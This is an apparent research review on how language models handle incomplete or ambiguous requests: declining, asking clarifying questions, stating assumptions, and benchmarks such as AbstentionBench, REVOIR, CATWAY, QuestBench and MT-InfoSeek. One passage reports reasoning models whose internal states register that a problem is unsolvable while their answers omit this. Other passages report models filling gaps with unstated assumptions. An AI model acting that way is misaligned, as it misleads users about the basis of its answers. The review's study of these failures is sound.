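Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems whose answers software can check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that models should decline to answer, including underspecified questions and questions with false premises. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in math and science, the subjects it focuses on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

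Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the cause directly. They had o3-mini alter competition math problems so that they no longer had a definite answer, for example by deleting a fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. When the problem no longer included "starting with 1", a model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That is a possible answer, but so is 7, if the numbers run from 1 to 69.

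Song and colleagues trained four small models on solvable math problems, with an instruction in every question to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The models still declined only 0% to 16% of unanswerable questions, and mostly close to 0%. When the researchers repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, three of the models declined 70% to 99% of unanswerable questions, including factual ones, which the training hadn't covered. The smallest model barely changed on math, where it declined at most 4% of unanswerable questions.

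Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on four tests of solvable problems, and by 3 to 10 points on a fifth, which had only 40 problems. A check of a sample of the altered training problems found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems.

The reward rule still gave no credit for declining a solvable problem and no penalty for a wrong answer, but "I don't know" was now the right response to some problems. A model trained only on solvable problems has no reason to check whether it has enough facts, and it often reaches an answer by filling the gap with an assumption.

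Later models show that reasoning training doesn't necessarily have this effect. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined 2.6%, though both are reasoning models. However, SimpleQA tests facts that a model may not have learned, and a model that is cautious about those can still overlook a fact that the user left out. The frontier models tested on incomplete legal questions in 2026 typically missed more than half of the gaps.

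### A default to decline

Research on models' internal activity offers some evidence about the immediate cause. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. A set of features, or patterns of internal activity, is active by default and leads the model to say it can't answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this default set, and the model answers. The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, because the name doesn't activate those other features. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model said that Batkin played chess.

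This is causal evidence, because changing the features changed the reply, but it concerns unfamiliar names in one model. Fever medicine and four-year-olds are very familiar subjects, so a question about them might switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even though the child's weight is missing. That would explain why models answer such questions so readily, but the experiment didn't test it. If so, the mechanism lets a model answer because it knows the subject, even when it doesn't know enough about the particular case.

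Reasoning models may have a similar problem. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), their internal states indicate that a problem can't be solved, but their responses fail to mention it. Findings like these explain how a model comes to answer, but not why training produced a model that works this way, so they are compatible with any of the explanations based on rewards.

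### The case for answering

A model that answers an incomplete request may be doing what the user wants. People leave out details to save effort and because they expect the listener to fill them in. For example, someone who asks for a pancake recipe probably doesn't want to be asked how many people they're feeding.

Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 real chatbot requests to estimate how often missing information matters. In 349 of them (58%), the user had left out only minor details, and a good answer was possible without them. Just over 23% were classified as lacking something critical. By that count, about three in four requests needed no question, and a model that asked about every gap would have bothered more than half of the users for little benefit. The researchers suspect that beginners leave out critical details more often than these users did, many of whom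 had experience with prompting.

The classifier assessed whether a good answer was possible, not what users would have preferred. Some users may have been happy to answer a quick question, and others may have wanted a rough answer immediately even though critical information was missing.

Guesses are also often right. When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject of each question, about half of the models' guesses were correct. A model with good reason to guess should still say what it assumed, but these models rarely did.

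## When asking is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if it improves the answer enough to justify the user's trouble in replying. Writing this comparison as a formula shows what a model would need to know to make it, and why answering without asking is sensible for a pancake recipe but wrong for a medicine dose.

### A rule for a single question

Suppose the likeliest reading of a request is right with probability p. A right answer is worth G to the user, a wrong one does harm L, and a question costs c. If the model answers at once, using the likeliest reading, the result is worth on average

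pG − (1 − p)L

If it asks instead, and the reply settles the matter, the result is worth G − c. Asking is better when

(1 − p)(G + L) > c

The left side is the chance that the guess is wrong, multiplied by the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. The same rule works for a missing fact if p is the probability that the model's assumed value is close enough.

Suppose a model has probability p = 0.7 of answering correctly without asking, a correct answer gains G = 10, a wrong answer loses L = 5, and asking a question subtracts c = 1. Answering immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 on average. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9 if the reply ensures a correct answer, so the model should ask. If p rises to 0.95 and a wrong answer does no harm, answering immediately is worth 9.5 and asking is still worth 9, so the model should answer.

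The rule also implies that a model should answer without asking only when its confidence is above 1 − c/(G + L). This threshold is 93% with the first set of numbers, and 99.8% if a wrong answer does harm of 500, as a wrong medicine dose might. The threshold for guessing rather than declining is much lower when G = 10 and L = 5, at 33%. A model that has learned only when to decline will therefore guess in many cases where it should ask.

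The gain from a reply, before subtracting the cost of the question, is called the value of information. In general it is

VoI = E_r[max_a E(U | a, r)] − max_a E(U | a)

where a is an answer the model could give, r is the user's reply and U is what the answer is worth to the user. The first term is the expected worth of the best answer after hearing the reply, and the second is the expected worth of the best answer now. In the first example the difference is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

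The value of information is an idea from the decision theory of the 1960s. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that this value is never negative, because a model can always ignore a reply and give the answer it would have given anyway. The value is zero when no possible reply would change the answer. By contrast, expected information gain, a common measure, counts any reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it affects the answer.

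### Users who can't reply, or who leave

The rule so far assumes a useful reply. Suppose the user gives one only with probability r, and otherwise the model falls back on its best guess. Asking is then worth its cost when

r(1 − p)(G + L) > c

With the first set of numbers, the model should still ask as long as the chance of a useful reply is above 22%. The parent may not own a scale, but may remember the weight from a recent checkup.

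A user who leaves is a worse outcome than one who can't reply, because the user who leaves doesn't even get the model's guess. If a fraction d of users leave when they see a question, asking is worth (1 − d)G − c. In the first example, asking is better as long as fewer than 35% leave. But if the model's guess is 90% likely to be right, answering is better once more than 5% leave. In close cases, the decision can depend on the exact value of d, which few developers will know precisely.

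### Stating an assumption or covering both cases

The model can also answer on its best guess and say what it assumed. Let s be the probability that a user whose request the model misread notices this, and k the cost of reading the wrong answer and correcting it. If the few extra words cost nothing, a stated assumption is worth

pG + (1 − p)[s(G − k) − (1 − s)L]

If every user the model misreads notices the wrong assumption, stating an assumption is better than asking whenever (1 − p)k is less than c. Every user has to answer a question, but only the users the model misread have to make a correction. This is a strong argument for stating assumptions in ordinary conversation, even when a correction takes twice the effort of answering a question.

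Covering every likely case is worth G − h, where h is the burden of the extra reading. The table compares the options for three requests, with G = 10, c = 1, k = 2 and h = 0.5.

| Response | p = 0.7, L = 5 | p = 0.95, L = 0 | p = 0.7, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer silently | 5.5 | 9.5 | −23 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| State the assumption, everyone notices an error | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| State the assumption, half notice an error | 7.45 | 9.7 | −6.8 |
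| Cover both cases | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Proceeding on a stated assumption is the best choice for the low-stakes request but risky for the high-stakes one. Stating the assumption also doesn't prevent harm that happens before the user can object, as when an agent deletes files from the wrong folder and only then reports which folder it assumed.

Covering both cases does well in all three columns because the user has only two answers to read and immediately recognizes the right one. The advantage shrinks as the number of cases grows, and some requests, such as a command to an agent, allow only one action. Covering every case also doesn't help users who don't know which one applies to them, such as a parent who is given a table of doses by weight but doesn't know the child's weight.

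### Estimating the value of a question

A model has to estimate all of these numbers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system for this in September 2026, called REVOIR, which needs no extra training. On ambiguous questions it works in four steps:

1. The model lists five possible readings and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, serve as probabilities.
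2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each reading. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. It drafts five questions. For each one, it imagines the reply a user with each reading would give, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. It subtracts the costs and asks only if the best question is worth more than answering now.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of answering also includes the information the correction would provide. The weak point is the first step, identifying the possible readings of the prompt, because if the model misses the one the user intended, it can't assign any value to asking about it.

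The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with GPT-4o-mini both playing the user and scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. The comparison methods were:

- answering at once;
- ReAct, a prompt that has the model reason in writing before it asks or answers;
- a majority vote over 20 ReAct samples;
- a version of REVOIR that maximizes information gain;
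- a rule that asks until uncertainty falls below a fixed level;
- a model fine-tuned to ask.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Exchanges" are questions plus corrections.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Exchanges, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
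| Information gain, best budget | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| Fixed uncertainty level | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Vote over 20 ReAct samples | 5.63 | 0.564 | 7.18 | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (ask-heavy version) | 3.28 | 0.451 | 4.97 | 0.493 |

REVOIR's advantage here comes more from asking fewer questions than from giving better answers. With the smallest budget, it asked half as many questions as ReAct and scored about the same, but used four times as many tokens. The vote over 20 samples got the highest score when the answer was final, but used more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR with the largest budget. On GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also scored higher than every version of ReAct when the answer was final. The information-gain and fixed-level methods came close to its score there but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

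When users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget. It also needed fewer exchanges in total at all but the smallest budget, while the other methods needed more. This is consistent with the arithmetic for stated assumptions, because a question is less valuable when the answer is easy to correct. More reasoning did not produce the same adjustment. GPT-5.4-mini with the ReAct prompt asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low".

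The gains per question were small for every method. With the smallest budget, REVOIR's questions raised the score by 0.042 in total, or about 0.02 each. A Llama model that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.62. If the burden of a question on the user equals a tenth of the value of a good answer, as in the first worked example, on average none of these methods should have asked. REVOIR asked anyway because its penalty applies only to messages that exceed a word budget, so a short question adds none.

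The questions seem to be more useful in a second test, where the system planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A strategy of always asking satisfied about 6 percentage points fewer than REVOIR, so asking many questions doesn't guarantee a good plan.

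Real users don't always cooperate, so in another test the simulated user declined to answer a fifth of the questions, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's final answers still scored highest. So far, though, REVOIR has been tested only with simulated users.

### Evidence on the alternatives to asking

The same experiments offer some evidence that a model can do better by covering several cases than by asking. When asked "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", GPT-5.4-mini named only the star of the 1947 film, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors in several film and television versions. At a higher reasoning setting, Gemini scored higher by answering immediately in this way than with any method that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalize length or the inclusion of versions the user hadn't meant, which amounts to setting h to zero, a nearly accurate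 assumption for a list of four actors.

People may also fail to notice when an answer rests on a wrong reading of the request. Nine volunteers read finished conversations, along with a description of what the user had meant, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues attribute six of the disagreements to answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. The sample is tiny, but these volunteers had the intended meaning in front of them, and a method that relies on users to catch mistakes will work less well if they miss some.

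### When one of the possibilities is dangerous

A robot that receives an unclear instruction has a third option, to refuse. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, presents a decision system for robots controlled by language models. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. The operator sets the losses. Derner's are:

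| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that an instruction is clear. If the other 10% is the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, the robot should carry it out, because the expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for asking. If the other 10% is the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the robot should ask, because the expected loss is 1.1, compared with 2 for carrying it out. A single confidence threshold can't produce both decisions, because the robot is 90% confident in each case.

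Derner also proves when asking is optimal in general. If q is the cost of a question, the condition is

q + Σ p_c κ(c) < min{R(execute), R(refuse)}

Here p_c is the probability of condition c, and κ(c) is the expected loss from the decision the robot makes after the reply. R is the expected loss from carrying out or refusing the instruction now. Asking is best when the cost of the question, plus the expected loss from any mistakes the robot still makes afterwards, is lower than the expected loss from the better of the other two options. If the reply always leads to the right action and refusing is never the better choice, this reduces to the rule at the start of the section.

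The κ term, unlike the simple rule, accounts for the danger that a robot asks whether a person really wants something unsafe, hears "yes", and does it. Derner assigns a loss of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction, which is equivalent to a loss of 1 for the question plus the expected loss from a one-in-twenty chance that the robot later carries the instruction out. In practice, CATWAY uses these fixed losses instead of working out the full condition for each instruction.

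To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has the language model classify the instruction ten times and rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky it is. A statistical model fitted to 432 labeled household instructions combines the results. The ratings matter because the ten classifications are often identical, and then they don't measure the language model's uncertainty. In two of the six model setups, a version that used only the classifications never carried out a clear instruction.

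On new household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives: a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the losses, and an agent that simply wrote its plan. CATWAY did significantly better in all 18 comparisons on household instructions, but in only 9 of 18 for two new kinds of robot. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The tests used written instructions and no physical robot, and Derner chose the selection rule after seeing test results. CATWAY also learned from labeled examples that the three alternatives didn't have. Even so, the prompt that stated the losses did poorly, which suggests that telling a model the losses isn't enough to make it act on them.

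### What a question costs the user

None of these experiments measured c, the cost of a question. REVOIR counts words, and CATWAY sets c to 1. Their results show how well a system weighs a given cost, but not what the actual cost is.

Time is the easiest part to estimate. If a question takes 15 seconds to read and answer, and a wrong answer wastes five minutes, then under the rule the model should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. But the user may be away, and then the time lost to the question is however long the work stops. Someone supervising several agents also has to divide their attention among all the agents' questions.

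The effort of finding the answer varies even more. A parent can answer "Which daughter do you mean?" in a second, but may have to weigh the child to answer "What does she weigh?" The number of words in the reply is a misleading measure of this effort, because "sixteen kilos" is a very short reply.

Annoyance is harder to measure, and it probably builds up. A fifth question is likely to bother users more than the first, and a question about something they have already said is likely to bother them more than either. Giving every question the same penalty ignores these differences. It also ignores the effect on later conversations, since users who find an assistant tiresome may stop bringing it the requests where a question would have helped.

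### Whose preferences a guess serves

A guess that is right for most people is wrong for the same people again and again. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a mathematical model in which users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. A user has n yes-or-no preferences, most of which match their group's. The assistant knows how common each group is, asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's benefit is

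U = n − k − B

so a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose 90% of travelers want museums and 10% want cafés, everyone's tastes match their group's exactly, and a trip involves three choices. Each choice that suits the traveler adds 1 to the benefit, and each question subtracts 1. If the assistant asks nothing, it plans for museums, so the majority get 3 and the minority get 0, for an average of 2.7. One question would reveal the traveler's group and give everyone 2. An assistant that maximizes the average will therefore never ask, and the café lovers will get the wrong trip every time. With 30 choices, the average is 27 without the question and 29 with it, so the assistant should ask.

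In the earlier rule, p is an average over users. The assistant can't tell the groups apart, so its p is 0.9 for every traveler, but its guess is certain to be wrong for those in the minority.

Park and colleagues then give more weight to the users who do worst. This can justify more questions, but in the two-group model, a very strong aversion to inequality can bring the best number back to zero, because questions burden the worst-off users too.

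They also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. The average benefit was highest with four questions. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number was nine, and with a stronger one it was all ten. No one answered any questions in this exercise, and it assumes that every user finds them equally burdensome. The benefit to minorities follows from the model's assumptions, but it seems very likely to hold where tastes really do cluster.

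In the sushi data, asking one or two questions did not raise the average benefit, but asking three or four did. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A system with that limitation would probably have asked nothing here.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, and lists faithfulness to human intent among its five core values. Summarizing the document in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a model facing an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can, and that it should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, seeking clarification or offering safer alternatives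 as needed.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on assumptions. One included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The October 2025 version told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and gave the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025).

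Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. It tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

Neither company gives its models a formula, and the numbers a formula needs would often be guesses. But their instructions reflect different parts of the rule. OpenAI's preference for covering the possibilities makes sense when there are few of them, as with the Santa question. Its older advice about sensitive actions is close to the value of information, because it directs the model to the assumptions that would change its actions. The phrases "as needed" and "when appropriate" don't specify how to weigh a small chance of serious harm against a small nuisance.

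Anthropic's test of genuine ambiguity is mostly about p. If Claude applied only this test, it would ask which *Annie* the user meant, even though naming three actresses would be quicker for everyone. The test also doesn't directly cover incomplete requests, such as the parent's question about fever medicine, which isn't ambiguous. Anthropic presumably expects Claude to use its judgment in such cases.

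## Choosing which question to ask

A model that has decided to ask still has to pick a question. If a parent wants to know how much fever syrup to give a four-year-old, the model could ask about the child's weight, the strength of the syrup or where the family keeps the bottle, but only the first two affect the dose. Researchers mainly compare possible questions by how much uncertainty the reply should remove or by how much it should improve the final answer.

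### Expected information gain

Entropy, which can measure how much a model's sampled answers disagree, can also measure uncertainty about which answer is true. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply:

EIG(q) = H(p) − Σ P(r | q) H(p | r)

Here p stands for the current probabilities of the possible answers, and the sum covers every possible reply r.

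In an example from Huang and colleagues, a player has to identify an animal that can swim, and four candidates remain: a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. "Does it have gills?" is true only of the shark. There is a 25% chance that the answer is yes, which leaves no uncertainty. If the answer is no, three animals remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the question gains 0.81 bits on average. "Is it warm-blooded?" separates the dolphin and the penguin from the shark and the turtle. Either answer leaves two animals, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the question gains 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can.

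### Information the answer doesn't need

Now suppose someone on a beach has seen one of these four animals and asks whether it is safe to swim. Only the shark would make it unsafe. Say correct advice scores 10, staying out needlessly scores −5, and swimming with a shark scores −100. If the model has to answer at once, it should advise staying out, which scores −1.25 on average. The table shows what each question would add.

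| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have gills? | 0.81 bits | 11.25 |
| Is it warm-blooded? | 1 bit | 7.5 |
| Does it have feathers? | 0.81 bits | 3.75 |

Asking about gills is worth the most because the answer always determines the advice. Asking about warm blood is more informative, but half the time the answer leaves open whether the animal is a shark or a turtle, which call for different advice. Once the user says the animal has no gills, asking about feathers would still gain 0.92 bits, but it would be worth nothing because the advice is the same for all three remaining animals.

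Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive expected information gain as a special case of the value of information. The two agree if the only aim is to reduce uncertainty, questions carry no penalty and answering reveals nothing about what the user meant. These conditions fit a guessing game better than they fit most requests. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weighed the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions carried a high penalty.

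The user also has to be able to answer the question. For example, few people on a beach can tell whether an animal has gills. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) recommends wording factual questions so that the answers take little effort to recall. "Did you earn more than $X?" is easier to answer than "Exactly how much did you earn?" The exact figure gives more information, but the easier question is enough if the advice depends only on whether the user's income is above $X.

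### Scoring questions in practice

For a real request, a system has to estimate the possible answers and how likely each one is. *CLAIM* (2026) describes one way to do this. Several language models answer the user's request, and the system groups answers that mean the same thing and computes their entropy. For each candidate question, it then simulates the user's reply, has the same models answer again and measures how much the entropy falls. It picks the question that reduces entropy the most.

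Like other methods based on disagreement, this one can miss a gap that every model fills with the same assumption, such as a typical weight for a four-year-old.

Information gain seems to predict success when the goal is to identify something. In *GuessingGame* (2025), models had to identify an object by asking open-ended questions. An increase of one standard deviation in information gain per question was associated with games that were 43% shorter. Questions about attributes such as size, material and shape produced the most information gain.

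Toles and colleagues scored questions by their effect on the final answer instead. They took trivia questions that require several facts and deleted one of the facts. For example, the text named the composer of a piece of music but no longer gave his date of birth, which was what the question asked for. One model asked a clarifying question, a second replied with a fact from a list of about 40, and a third answered the trivia question. The score was the share of the lost accuracy that the reply restored:

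recovery = (score with reply − score without it) / (score with all facts − score without reply)

GPT-4o's questions recovered 41.7% of the loss, and Llama 3 8B's recovered 26.9%. On a smaller set, GPT-4o recovered about half as much as one of the researchers did. A program that only repeated the trivia question recovered 22.5%, probably because the replying model favored facts that shared words with the question. Llama scored only 4.4 percentage points higher than this program, so its result is little evidence of skill at asking questions.

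### Missing facts as a constraint problem

To judge whether a model asked the right question, researchers need to know which question was right. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) establishes this by writing each request as a constraint problem, with variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target.

One of the paper's examples is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" The variables are the number she started with, the number she ate and the number left. The rule is that the number left equals the first minus the second. The number eaten is known, and the number left is the target. Only the starting number is missing, so the model should ask for it. An ambiguous request causes a problem earlier, when the model translates the request into a constraint problem, because it could translate into several.

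Some requests lack more than one fact. For the fever medicine, the rule might be

milliliters of syrup = weight × milligrams per kilo ÷ milligrams per milliliter

A model that has only the recommended milligrams per kilo still needs both the girl's weight and the strength of the syrup. A set of facts is sufficient if learning them would determine the target, whatever their values turned out to be. The size of the smallest sufficient set, which Huang and colleagues call k, measures how much is missing and is 2 in this example.

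This number is a worst case. If the model can ask only about gills, eggs and feathers, it needs all three facts to be certain of telling the four animals apart, so k is 3. But if the animal is a shark, one question about gills is enough to identify it. The number also depends on which facts the model can ask about. If it could ask whether the animal is warm-blooded and whether it has teeth, two facts would always be enough.

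### QuestBench: one missing fact

QuestBench contains problems that are missing at most one fact, and the model picks a question from a list. There are three types of task:

- **Logic.** The model reads rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", along with a few facts about her. It has to find out whether she has some other trait.
- **Planning.** The model has to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked. Some of these problems need no question.
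- **Math.** These are grade-school problems with one quantity removed, written either in words or as equations.

The table shows how often four models picked a correct question without seeing any worked examples.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Math, equations | Math, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
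| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The math problems were much smaller, with 3.5 variables on average, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. Li and colleagues suggest that developers may also have optimized their models for this sort of math. The logic and planning problems were long, but a standard search program allowed to look ten steps back from the target found a correct question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning ones.

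Models that could solve a problem when given all the facts could still fail to find what was missing when some were removed. Li and colleagues looked only at the problems each model could solve once the missing facts were restored. On these, Gemini's score for choosing questions was 37.4% in logic, the same as on the full set, and 53.8% in planning, up from 47.3%. Noticing that something was missing was also largely separate from identifying what it was, with a correlation of only 0.09 in logic.

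Newer models have scored higher on the logic problems. Huang and colleagues tested several on a rebuilt set. When told to pick exactly one missing fact, Gemini 3 Flash was right 78% of the time and GPT-5 58.5%, compared with 49.9% for o1-preview on the earlier set. The comparison is rough because the two sets aren't identical. When GPT-5 could ask several questions in turn, it obtained the missing fact in all 400 tasks, using 2.1 questions on average. The newer study didn't include the planning tasks.

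### MT-InfoSeek: up to four missing facts

Huang and colleagues published MT-InfoSeek, a test with 5,251 problems in five domains, in August 2026. Most of the problems require asking more than one question.

| Domain | Problems | What the model has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 3,480 | Missing quantities in a set of equations |
| Biology | 800 | The starting states of genes that control each other |
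| Logic | 600 | Traits of the imaginary Alice |
| Medicine | 370 | Symptoms and test results that lead to a recommendation |
| General knowledge | 1 | A hidden thing, in the game 20 Questions |

Outside math, the problems come in several versions with the same opening information but different correct answers, which brings the total to 9,006 tasks. A model therefore can't do well by always guessing the most likely answer. An earlier medical test, MediQ, lacked this safeguard, and a model with 30 billion parameters got 58% to 69% of its cases right from the incomplete description, without asking any questions.

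The main measure is whether the facts a model collected were enough to determine the answer, regardless of what it then said.

In one part of the test, the models read logic problems with one to three facts missing and estimated how many more facts they needed. They said that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. However, the prompt included an instruction to check, and every problem was incomplete, so a model that always reported a gap would have done just as well. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the much worse results of tests in which models simply answer.

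The estimates were mostly too low. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 gave the right number in 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three.

The models did even worse at naming the missing facts. No model picked the exact set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. With two missing, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 22% to 34.5% and GPT-5-mini from 11% to 14.5%. Most of the open models were also given the problems with all the facts supplied, and they solved at least 80% of them, so weak logic doesn't explain the low scores.

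### Stopping too early

In the main part of the test, the models asked one question at a time and decided when to answer. These are results for four models on logic problems with three facts missing.

| Model | Collected enough facts | Right answer | Average number of questions | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 | 79.0% |
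| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was among the best at naming the missing facts in advance, but here it asked fewer than three questions on average when it generally needed three facts. GPT-5 could name the exact three facts only 16.5% of the time, even when told there were three, but it nearly always collected enough by asking more questions than it needed. Much of this difference doesn't show up in the right-answer column, because the answer is yes or no and a model that stops early has an even chance of guessing it.

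The models stopped early even though the prompt stated that the initial facts were insufficient and instructed them to ask questions first. Huang and colleagues then rejected any answer that came before the third question. This raised how often Qwen3 30B collected enough facts from 27.5% to 53.2%, but GPT-5-mini hardly changed. The rejections also revealed roughly how much information was missing, and an ordinary user wouldn't know to make them.

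No model was best at every type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough facts in only 38% of the logic tasks with three missing facts. In the biology tasks it did so at least 88% of the time, even with four missing, while GPT-5 fell to between 51% and 63%. In the math problems, GPT-5-mini collected enough facts at least 99.8% of the time, however many were missing.

Asking questions over several turns usually worked better than asking the same number at once, because a model can use each reply to choose the next question. The exception was math, where some weaker models did worse when asking one question at a time because they stopped asking and guessed.

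### Recovering from a poor first question

In logic problems with two or three missing facts, a wasted first question did little harm if the second was useful. Huang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was useful with those in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough facts to solve the problem differed by less than 5 percentage points. The comparison leaves out conversations in which neither question was useful, so it doesn't mean that a poor start is harmless. There was also no penalty for asking questions, and a real user might have lost patience.

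Conversations were more likely to recover when the model's written reasoning had mentioned the needed facts among the things it might ask about. General remarks that more information was needed made almost no difference.

### The order of questions in medicine

The medical problems come from 59 diagnostic procedures in textbooks and guidelines, in which each finding determines what to ask next. In Huang and colleagues' example, a 35-year-old has pain in an arm. The model asks where the pain is worst, and the patient says the hand. The model then asks whether the fingers change color in the cold, and the patient says no. When asked next whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends, the patient says yes, which points to trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the question about color would have been pointless.

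When three facts were missing, GPT-5-mini gave the right recommendation in 82% of the conversations where it collected every fact in the textbook order, and in 62% of those where it collected every fact in a different order. Each percentage is based on only about 60 conversations. Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy, but the models chose their own order, so a poorer understanding of the case may have caused both the different order and the lower accuracy.

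In another of their experiments, including all 59 procedures in the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy from 55.7% to 88.4%. The two orders gave 98% and 93%, although only 15 conversations were out of order. Much of the difficulty in asking the right medical question therefore seems to come from not knowing the procedure.

### Different conclusions from the same replies

In 20 Questions, the models made up their own questions, and Huang and colleagues estimated each question's information gain using a pool of candidates. The pool for common animals, places, foods and objects had 405 candidates, so nine questions that each split the remaining candidates in half would be enough to find any of them. The models had 20 turns but didn't see the list, and GPT-5 found only 54% of the targets.

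More informative questions were generally associated with better results but didn't guarantee them. In one set of games, questions from Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3 4B both removed about 17% of the remaining uncertainty on average, but Gemini identified 46% of the targets and Qwen 21%. To test how well models use replies, separately from how well they choose questions, the researchers gave several models the same completed dialogues and had each name the target. Stronger models named it correctly more often, so some of the failures came from poor use of the replies.

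Most models also narrowed the options quickly at first and then slowed down. A broad question can rule out all the animals at once, but telling apart the last few similar objects takes a more precise question. In one failed game, a model established that the target was some kind of bear, then went back to candidates that its earlier questions had ruled out.

### Fixed lists, truthful replies and equal costs

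Except in 20 Questions, the models chose from a fixed list of facts, and every problem had a solution. A parent doesn't supply a list of permitted questions, so a model has to think to ask about the syrup's strength on its own. Scores on these tests may therefore overstate how well models would do in an ordinary conversation.

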